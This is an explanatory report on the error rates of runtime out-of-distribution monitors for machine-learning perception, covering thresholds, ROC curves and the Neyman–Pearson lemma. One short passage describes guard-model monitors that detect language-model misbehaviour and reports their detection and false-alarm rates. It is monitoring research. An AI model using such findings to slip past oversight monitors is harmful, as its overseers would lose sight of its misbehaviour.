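# False positive and false negative rates of runtime out-of-distribution monitors

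## What an out-of-distribution monitor does and the two ways it errs

A runtime out-of-distribution (OOD) monitor checks each input to a deployed machine-learning model and raises an alarm when the input looks unlike the model's training data. Most of the research concerns models that interpret camera images in safety-critical machines such as driverless cars, drones and landing aircraft. Inputs from the same distribution as the training data are called in-distribution, or normal. An OOD input comes from a different distribution. It may show a new kind of object, come from a changed sensor, or be captured in weather that the training images did not include.

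The monitor can err in two ways. It can raise an alarm on an input it should have accepted, which is a false positive or false alarm, or it can accept an input it should have flagged, which is a false negative or missed detection. The choice of threshold determines how often each error happens.

### Silent failure and what a monitor adds

A standard classifier chooses from a fixed list of classes. The network computes a raw number for each class, and a function called softmax turns these numbers into probabilities by taking the exponential of each and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. The probabilities of the known classes always add up to one, so no probability is left for "none of these". The exponential also turns a modest lead into a high probability. With ten classes, a class whose raw number is 3 above all the others gets a probability of 69%, and a lead of 5 gives 94%.

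The resulting confidence can be badly misleading. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, fed random noise to a network trained to read handwritten digits. The network gave its chosen digit an average probability of 91%, higher than the 86% it averaged on real digits that it misread.

Newer systems have the same weakness. An object detector draws a box around each object in an image and assigns it one of the known classes, even if the object belongs to none of them. In *Box-conditional Hypothesis Testing for Out-of-Distribution Object Detection* (Lee, Park and Kang, 2026), a detector labels a giraffe as a horse with confidence 0.96. Familiar objects in unfamiliar conditions can also cause confident errors. *Detecting Neural Network Failures through Spectral Analysis of Internal Activations* (2026) gives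 the example of a model trained on clear daytime images that misclassifies foggy or night scenes while its confidence stays high. Deployed vision systems often accept confident predictions automatically, so, as *A Canary in the Neural Mine* (Shin and Kim, 2026) points out, confident errors pass undetected into the rest of the system.

A monitor adds a separate check on each input *x*. It computes an OOD score *s*(*x*), which is higher the less the input resembles the training data, and raises an alarm if *s*(*x*) exceeds a threshold *τ*. The alarm triggers a fallback, which is whatever the system does instead of relying on the model. In their survey *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024) list several fallbacks: a simpler controller that does not depend on the model, a backup sensor, a human driver and an emergency stop. They also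 observe that most studies of monitors do not examine the fallback. This matters because an alarm is useful only if the fallback can still work when the alarm comes. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a framework for robots and similar machines, therefore recommends that designers specify a required response and a deadline for each monitored condition, along with the signal and the threshold.

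A complete monitor can be very simple. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, built one for a network that finds the runway in images taken during landing. It measures four properties of each image: brightness, saturation, entropy (roughly, how varied the pixel values are) and the amount of edges. They calculated each property's normal range from the training images, excluding a small share of extreme values, such as 1%. The monitor rejects an image if any of the four properties falls outside its range, so it needs no information from the runway network.

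### Two simple scores

Most monitors in the research literature do read something from the network, and two scores recur as points of comparison.

One is the model's highest class probability, reversed so that a low probability gives a high OOD score. This works to a degree, despite the 91% on pure noise, because the probability only has to be lower on unfamiliar inputs than on normal ones. Hendrycks and Gimpel tested a network trained on small photographs of ten kinds of object against photographs of scenes. When a normal image and a scene image are picked at random, the normal one has the higher top probability about 95% of the time. The score does much worse when the unfamiliar inputs are close to the training data. For a network that labels parts of speech, trained on newspaper text and tested on blogs, the figure was 61%, where guessing gives 50%. That network's average top probability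 on the blog text was 93%.

Shin and Kim identify a structural reason for such misses. One common image network describes each image with 768 internal numbers, which the top probability reduces to a single value. Small changes to those numbers along 767 of the 768 independent directions leave the top probability unchanged, to a first approximation. An input can therefore be unusual in many ways that the top probability does not reflect.

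The other score measures how far an input's features, the internal numbers just mentioned, lie from those of the training data. The designer computes the average features of each class in the training data, and at run time the monitor measures the distance from a new input's features to the nearest class average. The usual choice is the Mahalanobis distance, which gives less weight to deviations in directions where the training examples vary a lot. If *z* is the new feature vector, *m* the average of a class and *S* the covariance matrix that records this variation, the squared distance to that class is (*z* − *m*)ᵀ *S*⁻¹ (*z* − *m*).

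Lee and colleagues use a distance of this kind, and it separates the giraffe from the horses. After they adjust for box size and whether the image border cuts the box, only about 2 in 1,000 normal detections look as unusual as the giraffe, while 92 in 100 look as unusual as a real horse. The result depends on which network layer supplies the features. Layers that serve only to tell the known classes apart need not preserve what distinguishes an unknown object, and in Lee and colleagues' experiments, distances measured there separated unknown objects less well.

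### The monitor as a hypothesis test

Statistics has a standard framework for decisions of this form. Reehorst and Schniter (2025), in *Score Combining for Contrastive OOD Detection*, set the problem out as a test between two hypotheses:

- the null hypothesis H₀: the input comes from the normal distribution of inputs, which the training data represent;
- the alternative H₁: it does not.

Here "normal distribution" means the distribution of normal inputs, whatever its shape, and has nothing to do with the bell curve. An alarm amounts to rejecting the null hypothesis. Rejecting it when it is true is a type-I error, which is the false alarm. Keeping it when it is false is a type-II error, the missed detection. In symbols, with the score running upwards as above:

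P(type-I error) = P(*s*(*X*) > *τ* | H₀)

P(type-II error) = P(*s*(*X*) ≤ *τ* | H₁)

The giraffe's share of "2 in 1,000" is a p-value, the probability that a normal input would score at least as high as this one. A monitor that flags every input with a p-value of 5% or less has, in the ideal case, a false-alarm probability of 5%. A large p-value means only that the input is not unusual by this particular score, which does not prove that the input is normal.

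Under the null hypothesis, inputs come from one distribution, and the designer usually has plenty of examples from it. The alternative covers everything else, so *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) writes it as a family of distributions. If the designer knew exactly which unfamiliar inputs would arrive, some test would catch the most of them for a given false-alarm rate. Because the designer doesn't know, there is generally no single test that is best against every distribution in the family.

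In practice, a monitor with a fixed threshold has one false-alarm rate for a given stream of normal inputs, but a separate missed-detection rate for each kind of OOD input. Adding up the correct and incorrect rejections that Dario and colleagues report, the runway monitor rejected 99.8% of images with slight random noise but only 19.6% of images with a slight frosted blur, using the same thresholds. A missed-detection rate is therefore of little use unless it is reported with the kind of input it refers to.

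### Counting the errors

The false positive and false negative rates depend on which class is called "positive". In this report, the positive class is always what the monitor should flag, so a true positive is a correct alarm. Ferreira and colleagues use this convention. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (Dang, Delmas and colleagues, 2024) also uses it and notes that some papers use the reverse. In those papers, the names of the two rates are swapped.

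Write TP for the number of correct alarms, FP for false alarms, TN for normal inputs that the monitor accepts and FN for missed detections. Then

false positive rate (FPR) = FP / (FP + TN)

false negative rate (FNR) = FN / (FN + TP)

The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of acceptable inputs that the monitor flags, and the false negative rate (FNR) is the share of unacceptable inputs that it accepts. One minus the FNR is the detection rate, also called recall or the true positive rate. Measured on a test set, the FPR and FNR estimate the probabilities of type I and type II errors, respectively.

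Suppose a test set has 10,000 normal inputs and 200 OOD inputs, and the monitor flags 500 of the normal inputs and 160 of the OOD inputs.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal inputs | 500 (FP) | 9,500 (TN) | 10,000 |
| OOD inputs | 160 (TP) | 40 (FN) | 200 |
| Total | 660 | 9,540 | 10,200 |

The FPR is 500 / 10,000 = 5%, and the FNR is 40 / 200 = 20%.

Each rate has its own denominator, and most misreadings come from using a different one. In this table, the monitor missed 40 of the 200 OOD inputs, an FNR of 20%, although those misses are only 0.4% of all 10,200 inputs. The FPR is 5% of normal inputs, but 500 of the 660 alarms, about 76%, are false because normal inputs are so much more common. If the test set had held 400 OOD inputs of the same kinds, one would expect 80 misses, and the FNR would still be 20%.

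Overall accuracy, the share of all inputs that the monitor classifies correctly, is a poor substitute for the two rates. The monitor in the table classifies 9,660 of 10,200 inputs correctly (94.7%), but a monitor that never raised an alarm would classify 10,000 correctly (98.0%). Hendrycks and Gimpel warned in 2016 that when one class is far more common, a detector that always guesses that class gets a high accuracy.

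### Why one rate alone is not enough

A monitor can achieve a rate of 0 on either measure without being able to tell in-distribution inputs from out-of-distribution ones. Flagging every input gives an FNR of 0 and an FPR of 1, while flagging none gives an FPR of 0 and an FNR of 1.

A monitor that ignores the input and raises an alarm at random with probability *q* falls between these extremes. It flags a share *q* of both the normal and the OOD inputs, so its expected FPR is *q* and its expected FNR is 1 − *q*. On the test set above, the results would be as follows.

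| Monitor | Normal inputs flagged | OOD inputs missed | FPR | FNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flags everything | 10,000 | 0 | 100% | 0% |
| Flags nothing | 0 | 200 | 0% | 100% |
| Flags a random 5% (expected) | 500 | 190 | 5% | 95% |
| The monitor in the example | 500 | 40 | 5% | 20% |

The last two rows have the same FPR, so a report that gave only "5% false alarms" could describe either, though one monitor catches 160 of the 200 OOD inputs and the other catches about 10.

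For all three monitors without skill, the two rates add up to 1, so their sum is a quick check on any published pair. A sum near 1 means the alarms carry almost no information about whether an input is OOD. A sum well above 1 suggests that someone has read the score backwards. This is an easy mistake because Reehorst and Schniter, Lee and colleagues, and many others define scores that are high for normal inputs and raise the alarm when the score is low.

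The runway monitor rejected 19.6% of the slightly blurred images and 19.1% of the uncorrupted test images. Some of the uncorrupted images were themselves unusual, so 19.1% is not a clean false positive rate. Still, on the slightly blurred images the monitor did hardly better than rejecting a fifth of all images at random, which neither rate alone would have revealed.

### What each error costs

A false alarm usually reduces availability, the share of time the system can do its task. Dario and colleagues combined their OOD monitor with two others, which check the aircraft's position and attitude and the runway network's internal features. Together the three caught about half of the images on which the network made an error. They also rejected images that the network had handled correctly, and these made up 31% of all images. Dario and colleagues concluded that availability was too low for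 safety-critical use. When the fallback is a human check, false alarms waste the checker's time, and a checker who has dismissed many of them may well stop taking them seriously. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* counts alert overload among the ways a monitor can fail.

After a missed detection, the system acts without warning on an output that may be wrong, just as it would without a monitor. It may be somewhat worse off than without one if the operators have relaxed other precautions because they trust the monitor. The harm varies widely. Ferreira and colleagues stress that some OOD inputs are harmless, and missing one does no damage if the model happens to process it correctly. If the input is a pedestrian whom the model does not recognise, missing it may result in a death.

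Accepting more false alarms to reduce missed detections improves safety only when the fallback is safe. Handing control to a person is hazardous when the situation demands a fast reaction, and an emergency stop may be unsafe on a motorway. Automatic emergency braking is not an OOD monitor, but it offers a comparison. According to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026), NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, has investigated false activations in Daimler trucks, with 24 reported crashes or fires, but closed a separate inquiry into unexpected braking in 695,000 Teslas, citing low demonstrated hazard.

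## Deciding whether the monitor should catch unfamiliar inputs or wrong predictions

Nobody can calculate a monitor's false positive rate or false negative rate without first deciding which inputs it should flag. Researchers decide this in two main ways:

- the OOD target: the monitor should flag inputs from outside the training distribution;
- the model-error target: the monitor should flag inputs on which the model's prediction is wrong.

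Unfamiliar inputs and wrong predictions overlap, because models tend to make more mistakes on unfamiliar inputs. But a model can also be right about an unfamiliar input or wrong about a familiar one. In both cases, whether an alarm counts as a false positive depends on which of the two the monitor is meant to catch.

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, define both targets formally. Write *f*(*x*) for the model's prediction on an input *x*, and Ω(*x*) for the right answer. The model's scope is the set of inputs on which it is right:

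*D*<sub>*f*</sub> = {*x* : *f*(*x*) = Ω(*x*)}

Out-of-model-scope detection targets model errors, so a perfect monitor accepts every input in *D*<sub>*f*</sub> and flags the rest. If the target is OOD inputs instead, it accepts every input from the training distribution and flags the rest.

The OOD target depends only on the task and the training data, so it is the same for any two networks trained on the same images. The model-error target is specific to one network. Retraining that network changes which inputs it gets wrong, so an evaluator must measure the monitor's error rates again.

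A monitor can use the same score, such as the top class probability or the distance to the training features, to catch either unfamiliar inputs or wrong predictions. Hendrycks and Gimpel tested the top class probability on both tasks in 2016.

### The four combinations

An input is either normal or OOD, and the model is either right or wrong about it. An alarm then counts as follows.

| Input | Model's prediction | Alarm under the OOD target | Alarm under the model-error target |
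|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Right | False | False |
| Normal | Wrong | False | Correct |
| OOD | Right | Correct | False |
| OOD | Wrong | Correct | Correct |

If the monitor stays silent, each correct alarm in the table becomes a missed detection, and each false alarm becomes a correct acceptance.

Suppose a pedestrian detector misses someone in ordinary daylight, on a street much like those in its training images. An alarm would be useful, but under the OOD target it counts as a false positive. *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection From a Human-Centric Perspective* (2022) criticises the usual way of scoring monitors for this reason, and shows that the choice of target can change which monitor scores better. On FPR95, an error rate for which lower is better, the top class probability did 27.54% worse than the GradNorm score when every normal test image counted as acceptable, but 16.55%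 better when only the correctly classified ones did.

The two targets disagree in the opposite way when a model trained on dry roads makes correct predictions on a snowy scene. A monitor meant to catch OOD inputs should still raise an alarm, but for a monitor meant to catch model errors, that alarm is a false positive that interrupts a working system.

This second disagreement cannot arise if the OOD input belongs to a new class, because the model's prediction is then always wrong. For example, a model that can only answer "cat" or "dog" will misclassify every frog.

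### Where OOD begins

The model-error target needs a right answer to compare with the prediction. The OOD target needs a boundary around the training distribution, which is harder to supply. How hard depends on the kind of OOD input, and Guérin and colleagues distinguish three:

- New classes, also called semantic shift: the right answer is not among the classes the model knows.
- Changed conditions, also called covariate shift: the inputs look different, because of weather or a failing sensor for example, but the known classes still apply. In symbols, *p*(*x*) changes while *p*(*y*|*x*), the probability of each label given the input, stays the same.
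- Adversarial changes: someone alters the input on purpose, usually too slightly for a person to notice, to make the model fail with high confidence.

The boundary between familiar and unfamiliar inputs is clearest for new classes. A dinosaur, for example, falls outside a list of ten classes that doesn't include dinosaurs. Changed conditions may have no natural boundary. Guérin and colleagues took a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of ten kinds of object, and brightened the test images in steps.

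| Brightness factor | Share of images classified correctly |
|---|---|
| 1 (original) | 0.937 |
| 2 | 0.804 |
| 3 | 0.552 |
| 4 | 0.379 |

At factor 2, the network has lost 13 percentage points of accuracy but still classifies four in five images correctly. Someone could reasonably call those images normal or OOD, and the results don't show at which step OOD begins. At the strongest brightening, some images are so washed out that it is unclear whether "dog" is still the right answer, which makes the model-error target ambiguous too.

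The same alteration can be a changed condition in one task and a new class in another. Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*, treat ink on a photograph of a skin lesion as a changed condition, because the lesion is still either benign or malignant. They treat ink on a pill or a metal nut as a new class, because it is a type of defect absent from the training images. They define OOD separately for each dataset and argue that nobody can fix an absolute boundary in advance, because that would require a perfect OOD detector.

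Researchers usually avoid the problem of defining OOD by declaring the held-out test images normal and a different dataset, or altered copies of the test images, OOD. Another approach is to have people label the images, but Guérin and colleagues object that images that look strange to a person are not necessarily difficult for a network. They suggest a less ambiguous definition, under which a set of images is OOD if the model's accuracy on it falls below a level the user has chosen. This definition works for detecting a drop in performance over a period of use, but it cannot classify a single image, as a runtime monitor must.

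Studies therefore label inputs from changed conditions inconsistently. According to *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution* (2024), some count them all as normal, some count them all as OOD, and some more recent ones divide them, in one case by whether the model classifies them correctly. *ImageNet-OOD* (2023) notes that most work avoids the issue by testing only on new classes.

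The choice of convention can affect the error rates more than the choice of monitor does. For example, the network gets 804 right and 196 wrong out of 1,000 of the images at brightness factor 2. A hypothetical monitor raises 300 alarms on these images, 150 on right predictions and 150 on wrong ones.

- If all 1,000 images count as normal, the FPR is 30%, and there is no FNR because there was nothing to catch.
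- If all 1,000 count as OOD, the FNR is 70%, and there is no FPR because no alarm could be false.
- If the model's answer decides, the FPR is 150 / 804 = 19% and the FNR is 46 / 196 = 23%.

*Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), a survey, defines OOD inputs as those to which the model "cannot or does not want to generalize", which covers both targets. Testing can show whether a model is able to handle an input, but it can't settle whether the model should, which is a decision for the people who design and approve the system.

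### What a perfect OOD detector misses

The choice between the two targets would matter little if they nearly always agreed in practice. Guérin and colleagues tested whether they do, using three sets of small images as normal data: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (which has 100 classes) and SVHN (photographs of house numbers). They paired each with nine OOD sets: three with new classes, three with changed conditions (brightening, blur and coarser pixels) and three with adversarial changes. This gave 27 OOD datasets and, with two network designs, 54 test cases.

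They first simulated a perfect OOD detector by flagging every OOD image and nothing else, which was possible because they already knew which images were OOD. They then checked how well those flags matched the networks' errors.

For new classes, the median recall was below 0.93, so in at least half of the cases the perfect detector missed more than 7% of the network's errors. Every missed error was a normal image that the network had misclassified. Recall was even lower for changed conditions and adversarial changes, where the network makes fewer errors on the OOD images, so its errors on normal images make up a larger share of the total. For these two kinds of OOD data, the detector also rejected many correct predictions.

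To see how large the gap can be, suppose a perfect OOD monitor runs on a test set of 10,000 normal and 200 OOD inputs, as in the earlier example. This time, the OOD inputs come from changed conditions.

| | Model right | Model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal inputs (all accepted) | 9,700 | 300 | 10,000 |
| OOD inputs (all flagged) | 80 | 120 | 200 |
| Total | 9,780 | 420 | 10,200 |

Under the OOD target, the FPR and the FNR are both zero. Under the model-error target, the monitor catches 120 of the 420 errors and misses 300, an FNR of 71%. It also flags 80 of the 9,780 correct predictions, an FPR of 0.8%. The model is wrong on only 3% of normal inputs, but normal inputs are so numerous that they account for most of its errors.

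These figures depend heavily on the share of OOD inputs in the test set. If it had 10,000 OOD inputs instead of 200, and the model got the same proportion of them wrong, it would make 6,000 errors on them. The same monitor would then miss 300 of 6,300 errors, an FNR of 5%, while its FPR would rise to 4,000 / 13,700 = 29%. Both rates would still be zero under the OOD target.

The same caution applies to the figure of 0.93. With equal numbers of normal and new-class images, the figure comes out at 0.93 if the network misclassifies 7.5% of the normal ones. Where unfamiliar inputs are rare, as in most deployed systems, a perfect OOD detector would catch a smaller share of the errors than it did in these experiments.

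Guérin and colleagues also compared six real monitors across the 54 cases. Two of them, the Mahalanobis distance and Outside-the-Box, used the network's features. Outside-the-Box draws boxes around the feature values seen in training and flags anything outside them. The other four used the network's outputs: the top class probability, a related score called energy, and a version of each with ReAct, which clips extreme internal values.

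Outside-the-Box clearly had the highest recall for model errors but not for OOD inputs, and the benefit of clipping was clearest for model errors. A designer who picked a monitor from OOD results could therefore pick the wrong one for catching errors. For every monitor except Outside-the-Box, which needs no threshold, the comparison used the threshold that gave the best balance of precision and recall on the test data. Designers of real systems do not have that information, so the results show what the scores can achieve under favourable conditions.

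The target also affects how a designer should build the monitor. Most monitors learn what is normal from all the training images, including any that the network gets wrong. One of the networks misclassified 127 of its 50,000 training images, and in a two-dimensional plot of the data these tended to lie far from the rest of their class. Including them stretches the boxes that Outside-the-Box draws. Leaving such images out takes almost no effort, and when Guérin and colleagues did so, Outside-the-Box's average recall for model errors rose slightly, from 0.75 to 0.77, while its average precision stayed at 0.68.

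### What OOD scores measure

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) argues that the usual scores do not measure whether an input is OOD, at least when they come from a classifier trained only on the known classes. An input from the training distribution can lie far from the training features or leave the model unsure which known label to give, and an input from a different distribution may do neither.

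In one experiment, a network trained on aeroplanes, cats and trucks was shown dogs. Its training had not required features that separate dogs from cats, so the two overlapped almost completely in the network's feature space. A randomly chosen dog got a higher Mahalanobis distance than a randomly chosen normal image only about 54% of the time, hardly better than the 50% expected from guessing. When the OOD score is based on the top class probability, normal photographs that contain several objects get high scores because the model splits its probability among the objects. Across 14 networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, scores based on the model's outputs missed more than 60% of OOD images on average, at thresholds that falsely flagged 5% of normal ones.

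How much Li and colleagues' argument counts against these scores depends on what the monitor is meant to catch. An alarm on a photograph with several objects is a false positive if the target is OOD inputs, but it may well be correct if the target is model errors, since the model is more likely to be wrong on such a photograph. The dog that looks like a cat is a missed detection under both targets. The argument therefore weakens the claim that these scores detect a change of distribution, but leaves open how well they predict errors.

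They also found that improving OOD detection can make the model itself less accurate. A common technique, outlier exposure, trains a network to give low-confidence predictions on a collection of unfamiliar images. It improved detection on most of the new-class tests but cut the network's accuracy under changed conditions by more than 10%, a loss that OOD detection rates don't measure.

A system may still succeed on OOD inputs. *VLA-Scope* (Zhu, Liu and Liu, 2026) tested a model that turns camera images and written instructions into movements of a simulated robot arm. In 1,400 runs under OOD conditions, such as changes to the lighting, the camera position or the wording of the instruction, the robot completed the task 751 times and failed 649 times. Failure rates ranged from 27.5% when the layout of objects changed to 77.5% when the camera moved.

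Their OOD detector, which had trained on examples of the same kinds of change, detected OOD starts well, flagging 85% of them and 6% of the normal ones. It was much less useful for predicting failure. Among the OOD runs, it flagged 604 of the 649 that failed but also 580 of the 751 that succeeded, so its FNR for failure was 7% and its FPR was 77%. These rates add up to 84%, not far below the 100% expected from flagging runs at random.

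Zhu and colleagues therefore added a second monitor that predicts failure from the type of change, the robot's movements and the model's internal features. After 60 movements, it had an FNR of 29% and an FPR of 13%. However, the robot has already acted by the time this monitor has gathered its evidence, whereas the OOD detector produces its result before the first movement.

A similar gap appears in monitors for language models, which are meant to catch unsafe conversations rather than OOD inputs or wrong predictions as such. In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) trained a guard model, which classifies conversations as safe or unsafe, and tested it on seven kinds of misbehaviour absent from its training data. With the threshold set to flag 1% of ordinary safe conversations, it caught 38.8% of the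 misbehaviour on average. Adding a Mahalanobis distance raised that to 44.8%.

The combined monitor also flagged 98.4% of harmless conversations in Swahili, a language missing from its training data, while the guard model alone flagged none. That would be an excellent detection rate if the goal were to catch OOD inputs, but it is a false positive rate if the goal is to catch unsafe conversations. The 1% false positive rate measured on ordinary conversations did not predict it. Adding 20 harmless Swahili examples to the data behind the distance score cut the rate to 7.6% without reducing the detection of misbehaviour. This fix is easy, but it only works for harmless kinds of unfamiliar input that someone has already noticed.

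### Reasons to keep the OOD target

Guérin and colleagues conclude that researchers should judge runtime monitors by the model-error target. The experiments support their central point, that good OOD results do not show that a monitor catches errors. There are still three serious reasons to keep the OOD target.

One objection to judging monitors by wrong predictions is that the correct answers are missing in use. Nobody knows straight away that a driverless car has misread a sign, so nobody can directly count the errors its monitor missed. Guérin and colleagues reply that evaluation uses labelled test data, where predictions are easy to compare with the right answers. OOD labels are also missing in use, but they can be easier to obtain afterwards. An operator can pick out foggy journeys from weather records, while finding the model's errors requires someone to mark every pedestrian in the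 images.

A wrong prediction also needs a definition. For object detectors, researchers commonly accept a predicted box if the area it shares with the true box is at least 50% of the area the two cover together. Dario and colleagues required 70% for their runway network because landing requires precision, and they counted a whole image as wrong if it contained any false or missing box. A laxer rule would have given the monitor fewer errors to catch and changed its false positive and false negative rates. Some errors are also more serious than others. *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (2026) tries to predict only one dangerous error, a detector missing a person.

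A second reason is that a right answer on a strange input may be luck. At brightness factor 4, the network classified 37.9% of images correctly. If a monitor flagged 1,000 such images, 379 of those alarms would count as false under the model-error target. Few people would want a car to keep driving on a model that is wrong more often than right, so it seems odd to count those alarms against the monitor. One reply is that the alarms still discarded 379 correct answers, and the evaluator should record that loss even if it was worth accepting. Another is to predict the size of the model's error instead of sorting inputs into two groups. *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* describes work by Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues that does this using OOD scores. Individual lucky answers then matter less, because the prediction reflects how the model usually performs on inputs with similar scores.

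The third reason is caution. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, start from the operational design domain, the set of conditions the system was built for. The safety case, the documented argument that the system is safe enough, covers only those conditions. Outside them, nobody can assume that the system's safety guarantees hold, even if its next few predictions are right. Dario and colleagues accept on similar grounds that an OOD monitor will reject images the model handles well, and consider this tolerable because such images are rare in practice.

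This is a good argument for stopping the system outside its design domain, but being OOD is not the same as being outside that domain. In an example from Hodge and colleagues, a car built for Europe meets a Chinese traffic sign, which is outside the domain. A rare European sign is inside it, even if it appears in only a few training images. The designers promised that the car would cope with that sign, so rejecting it is a system failure, even if it is the safe thing to do. Rejecting unfamiliar inputs also doesn't prevent errors on familiar ones.

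A designer can combine the two concerns by having the monitor flag any input that is outside the specified conditions or wrongly predicted. If the 200 OOD inputs in the worked example count as outside those conditions, there are 500 inputs to flag. The perfect OOD monitor flags only the 200 OOD inputs, so its FPR is zero and its FNR is 60%. Dario and colleagues instead give each problem its own monitor, as with the three they combined for the runway network. They would judge the monitor that reads the network's internal features only by whether the predictions were correct. Their experiment supports using separate monitors, since this one caught far fewer of the errors on corrupted images than the monitor that examined the images directly.

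## How the threshold, the base rate and the costs set the trade-off

After deciding which inputs the monitor should flag, a designer chooses the threshold *τ*, which sets both error rates. Moving it lowers one rate only by raising the other. The best threshold depends on how common OOD inputs are and on the cost of each type of error. The calculations below use the OOD target, but they also hold for the model-error target if "OOD" is replaced with "wrongly predicted" and "normal" with "correctly predicted".

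### Overlapping scores

If every OOD input scored higher than every normal one, a threshold between the two groups would make no errors. In practice the scores overlap. Suppose that the scores of normal inputs follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, written N(0,1), and that the scores of OOD inputs follow N(2,1), a curve of the same shape centred on 2. Real scores rarely follow bell curves exactly, but the arithmetic is easy and the pattern is general. Write Φ(*z*) for the probability that a value drawn from N(0,1) is below *z*. Then

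FPR = 1 − Φ(*τ*)

FNR = Φ(*τ* − 2)

Raising *τ* makes the first expression smaller and the second larger.

| Threshold | FPR | FNR | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 2.3% | 97.7% |
| 1.0 | 15.9% | 15.9% | 84.1% |
| 1.645 | 5% | 36% | 64% |
| 2.33 | 1% | 63% | 37% |
| 3.0 | 0.1% | 84% | 16% |

At a threshold of 1.0, halfway between the two means, the false positive and false negative rates are equal. If a designer sets the threshold to allow only 1% false alarms, the monitor misses nearly two thirds of the OOD inputs.

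*Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance* (Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund, 2023) recommends plotting both error rates against the threshold, because the plot also shows how much the error rates would rise if the threshold were badly placed. Two monitors may each have a threshold that makes no errors on the test data. If the gap between normal and OOD scores is wide for the first monitor and narrow for the second, a small mistake in the threshold does no harm to the first but could cause many errors in the second.

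### The ROC curve

Plotting the detection rate against the FPR for every possible threshold gives the ROC curve, short for "receiver operating characteristic", a name that comes from wartime radar. The FPR runs along the horizontal axis and the detection rate up the vertical one. A very high threshold puts the monitor at the bottom left corner, where it never raises an alarm. As the threshold falls, the example monitor moves up and to the right through these points:

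- FPR 1%, detection rate 37%
- FPR 5%, detection rate 64%
- FPR 15.9%, detection rate 84.1%
- FPR 50%, detection rate 97.7%

The ROC curve ends at the top right corner, where the monitor flags every input. A perfect monitor would sit at the top left corner, and monitors that raise alarms at random lie on the diagonal. Many papers summarize the curve by the area under it (AUROC), which is about 0.92 here.

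The curve climbs steeply at first and then flattens. Lowering the threshold from 2.33 to 1.645 adds 4 percentage points to the FPR and 27 to the detection rate. Lowering it from 1.0 to 0 adds 34 points to the FPR and only 14 to the detection rate, because most OOD inputs already trigger an alarm at 1.0.

A monitor can also reach any point on the straight line between two points of its ROC curve by choosing between their thresholds at random for each input, with fixed probabilities. Provost and Fawcett use this in *Robust Classification for Imprecise Environments* to show that a dip in a measured ROC curve is never worth using, since randomising between the thresholds on either side does better.

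The curves of two monitors may cross, in which case neither is better at every FPR. Suppose a second monitor also gives normal inputs scores from N(0,1), but its OOD scores have a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 2. At an FPR of 1%, it misses 37% of OOD inputs, against 63% for the original monitor. At an FPR of 50%, it misses 7%, against 2% for the original. The curves cross at an FPR of 15.9%. The original monitor has a slightly larger area under its curve, but the second is better for a designer who can tolerate only a few false alarms.

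### The Neyman–Pearson lemma

A threshold on a score is only one way of deciding which inputs to flag. Neyman and Pearson (1933), in *On the Problem of the most Efficient Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, worked out which rule makes the fewest type-II errors for a given probability of a type-I error. For a monitor, their answer rests on the likelihood ratio

*L*(*x*) = *p*<sub>ood</sub>(*x*) / *p*<sub>id</sub>(*x*)

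where *p*<sub>ood</sub> and *p*<sub>id</sub> are the probability densities of OOD and normal inputs. A ratio of 5 means that an input like *x* is five times as likely to turn up among OOD inputs as among normal ones. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, if a monitor flags the inputs whose ratio exceeds some constant *k*, no other rule with the same FPR or a lower one has a higher detection rate.

The proof compares the set of inputs that this rule flags, *A*, with any other set that has the same FPR, *B*. Inputs in both sets don't affect the comparison, so only those in *A* alone or *B* alone matter. Because the FPRs are equal, a normal input is equally likely to fall in either group. Every input in *A* alone is more than *k* times as likely among OOD inputs as among normal ones, while every input in *B* alone is at most *k* times as likely. *A* therefore catches at least as many OOD inputs as *B*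 does. The same argument applies even more strongly if *B* has a lower FPR than *A*.

In the example, the likelihood ratio of a score *s* is exp(2*s* − 2). This ratio rises with *s*, so flagging the highest scores is the same as flagging the highest ratios. Therefore, at an FPR of 5%, any rule based on this score misses at least 36% of the OOD inputs. The likelihood ratio at the threshold is also the slope of the ROC curve there, which is 1 at a threshold of 1.0 and about 14 at 2.33.

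The Neyman-Pearson lemma applies to one known distribution of OOD inputs. With several possible distributions there is generally no single best test, but Neyman and Pearson found exceptions. For example, if in-distribution scores follow a bell curve and OOD scores follow the same curve shifted upwards, the best cut-off for a 5% false positive rate is 1.645 standard deviations above the in-distribution mean, however large the shift.

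Image brightness can shift in either direction, and no single rule is best at detecting both shifts. Suppose that brightness, suitably scaled, follows N(0,1) for normal images, N(2,1) for overexposed images and N(−2,1) for dark images. Flagging values above 1.645 catches 64% of the overexposed images and almost none of the dark ones. Flagging values above 1.96 or below −1.96 catches 52% of each. Both rules have an FPR of 5%. The runway monitor described earlier uses a two-sided rule for its brightness check, so it catches dark images but misses some overexposed ones that a one-sided rule with the same FPR would catch.

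*Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues, 2026) points out that the likelihood ratio remains the best score whether the designer limits one error rate or weighs the two errors against each other, and that only the cut-off changes. Designers can't compute the ratio because they don't know either density, so every practical OOD score is a substitute for it. The quality of the substitute depends on which OOD inputs occur.

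### One false positive rate and many false negative rates

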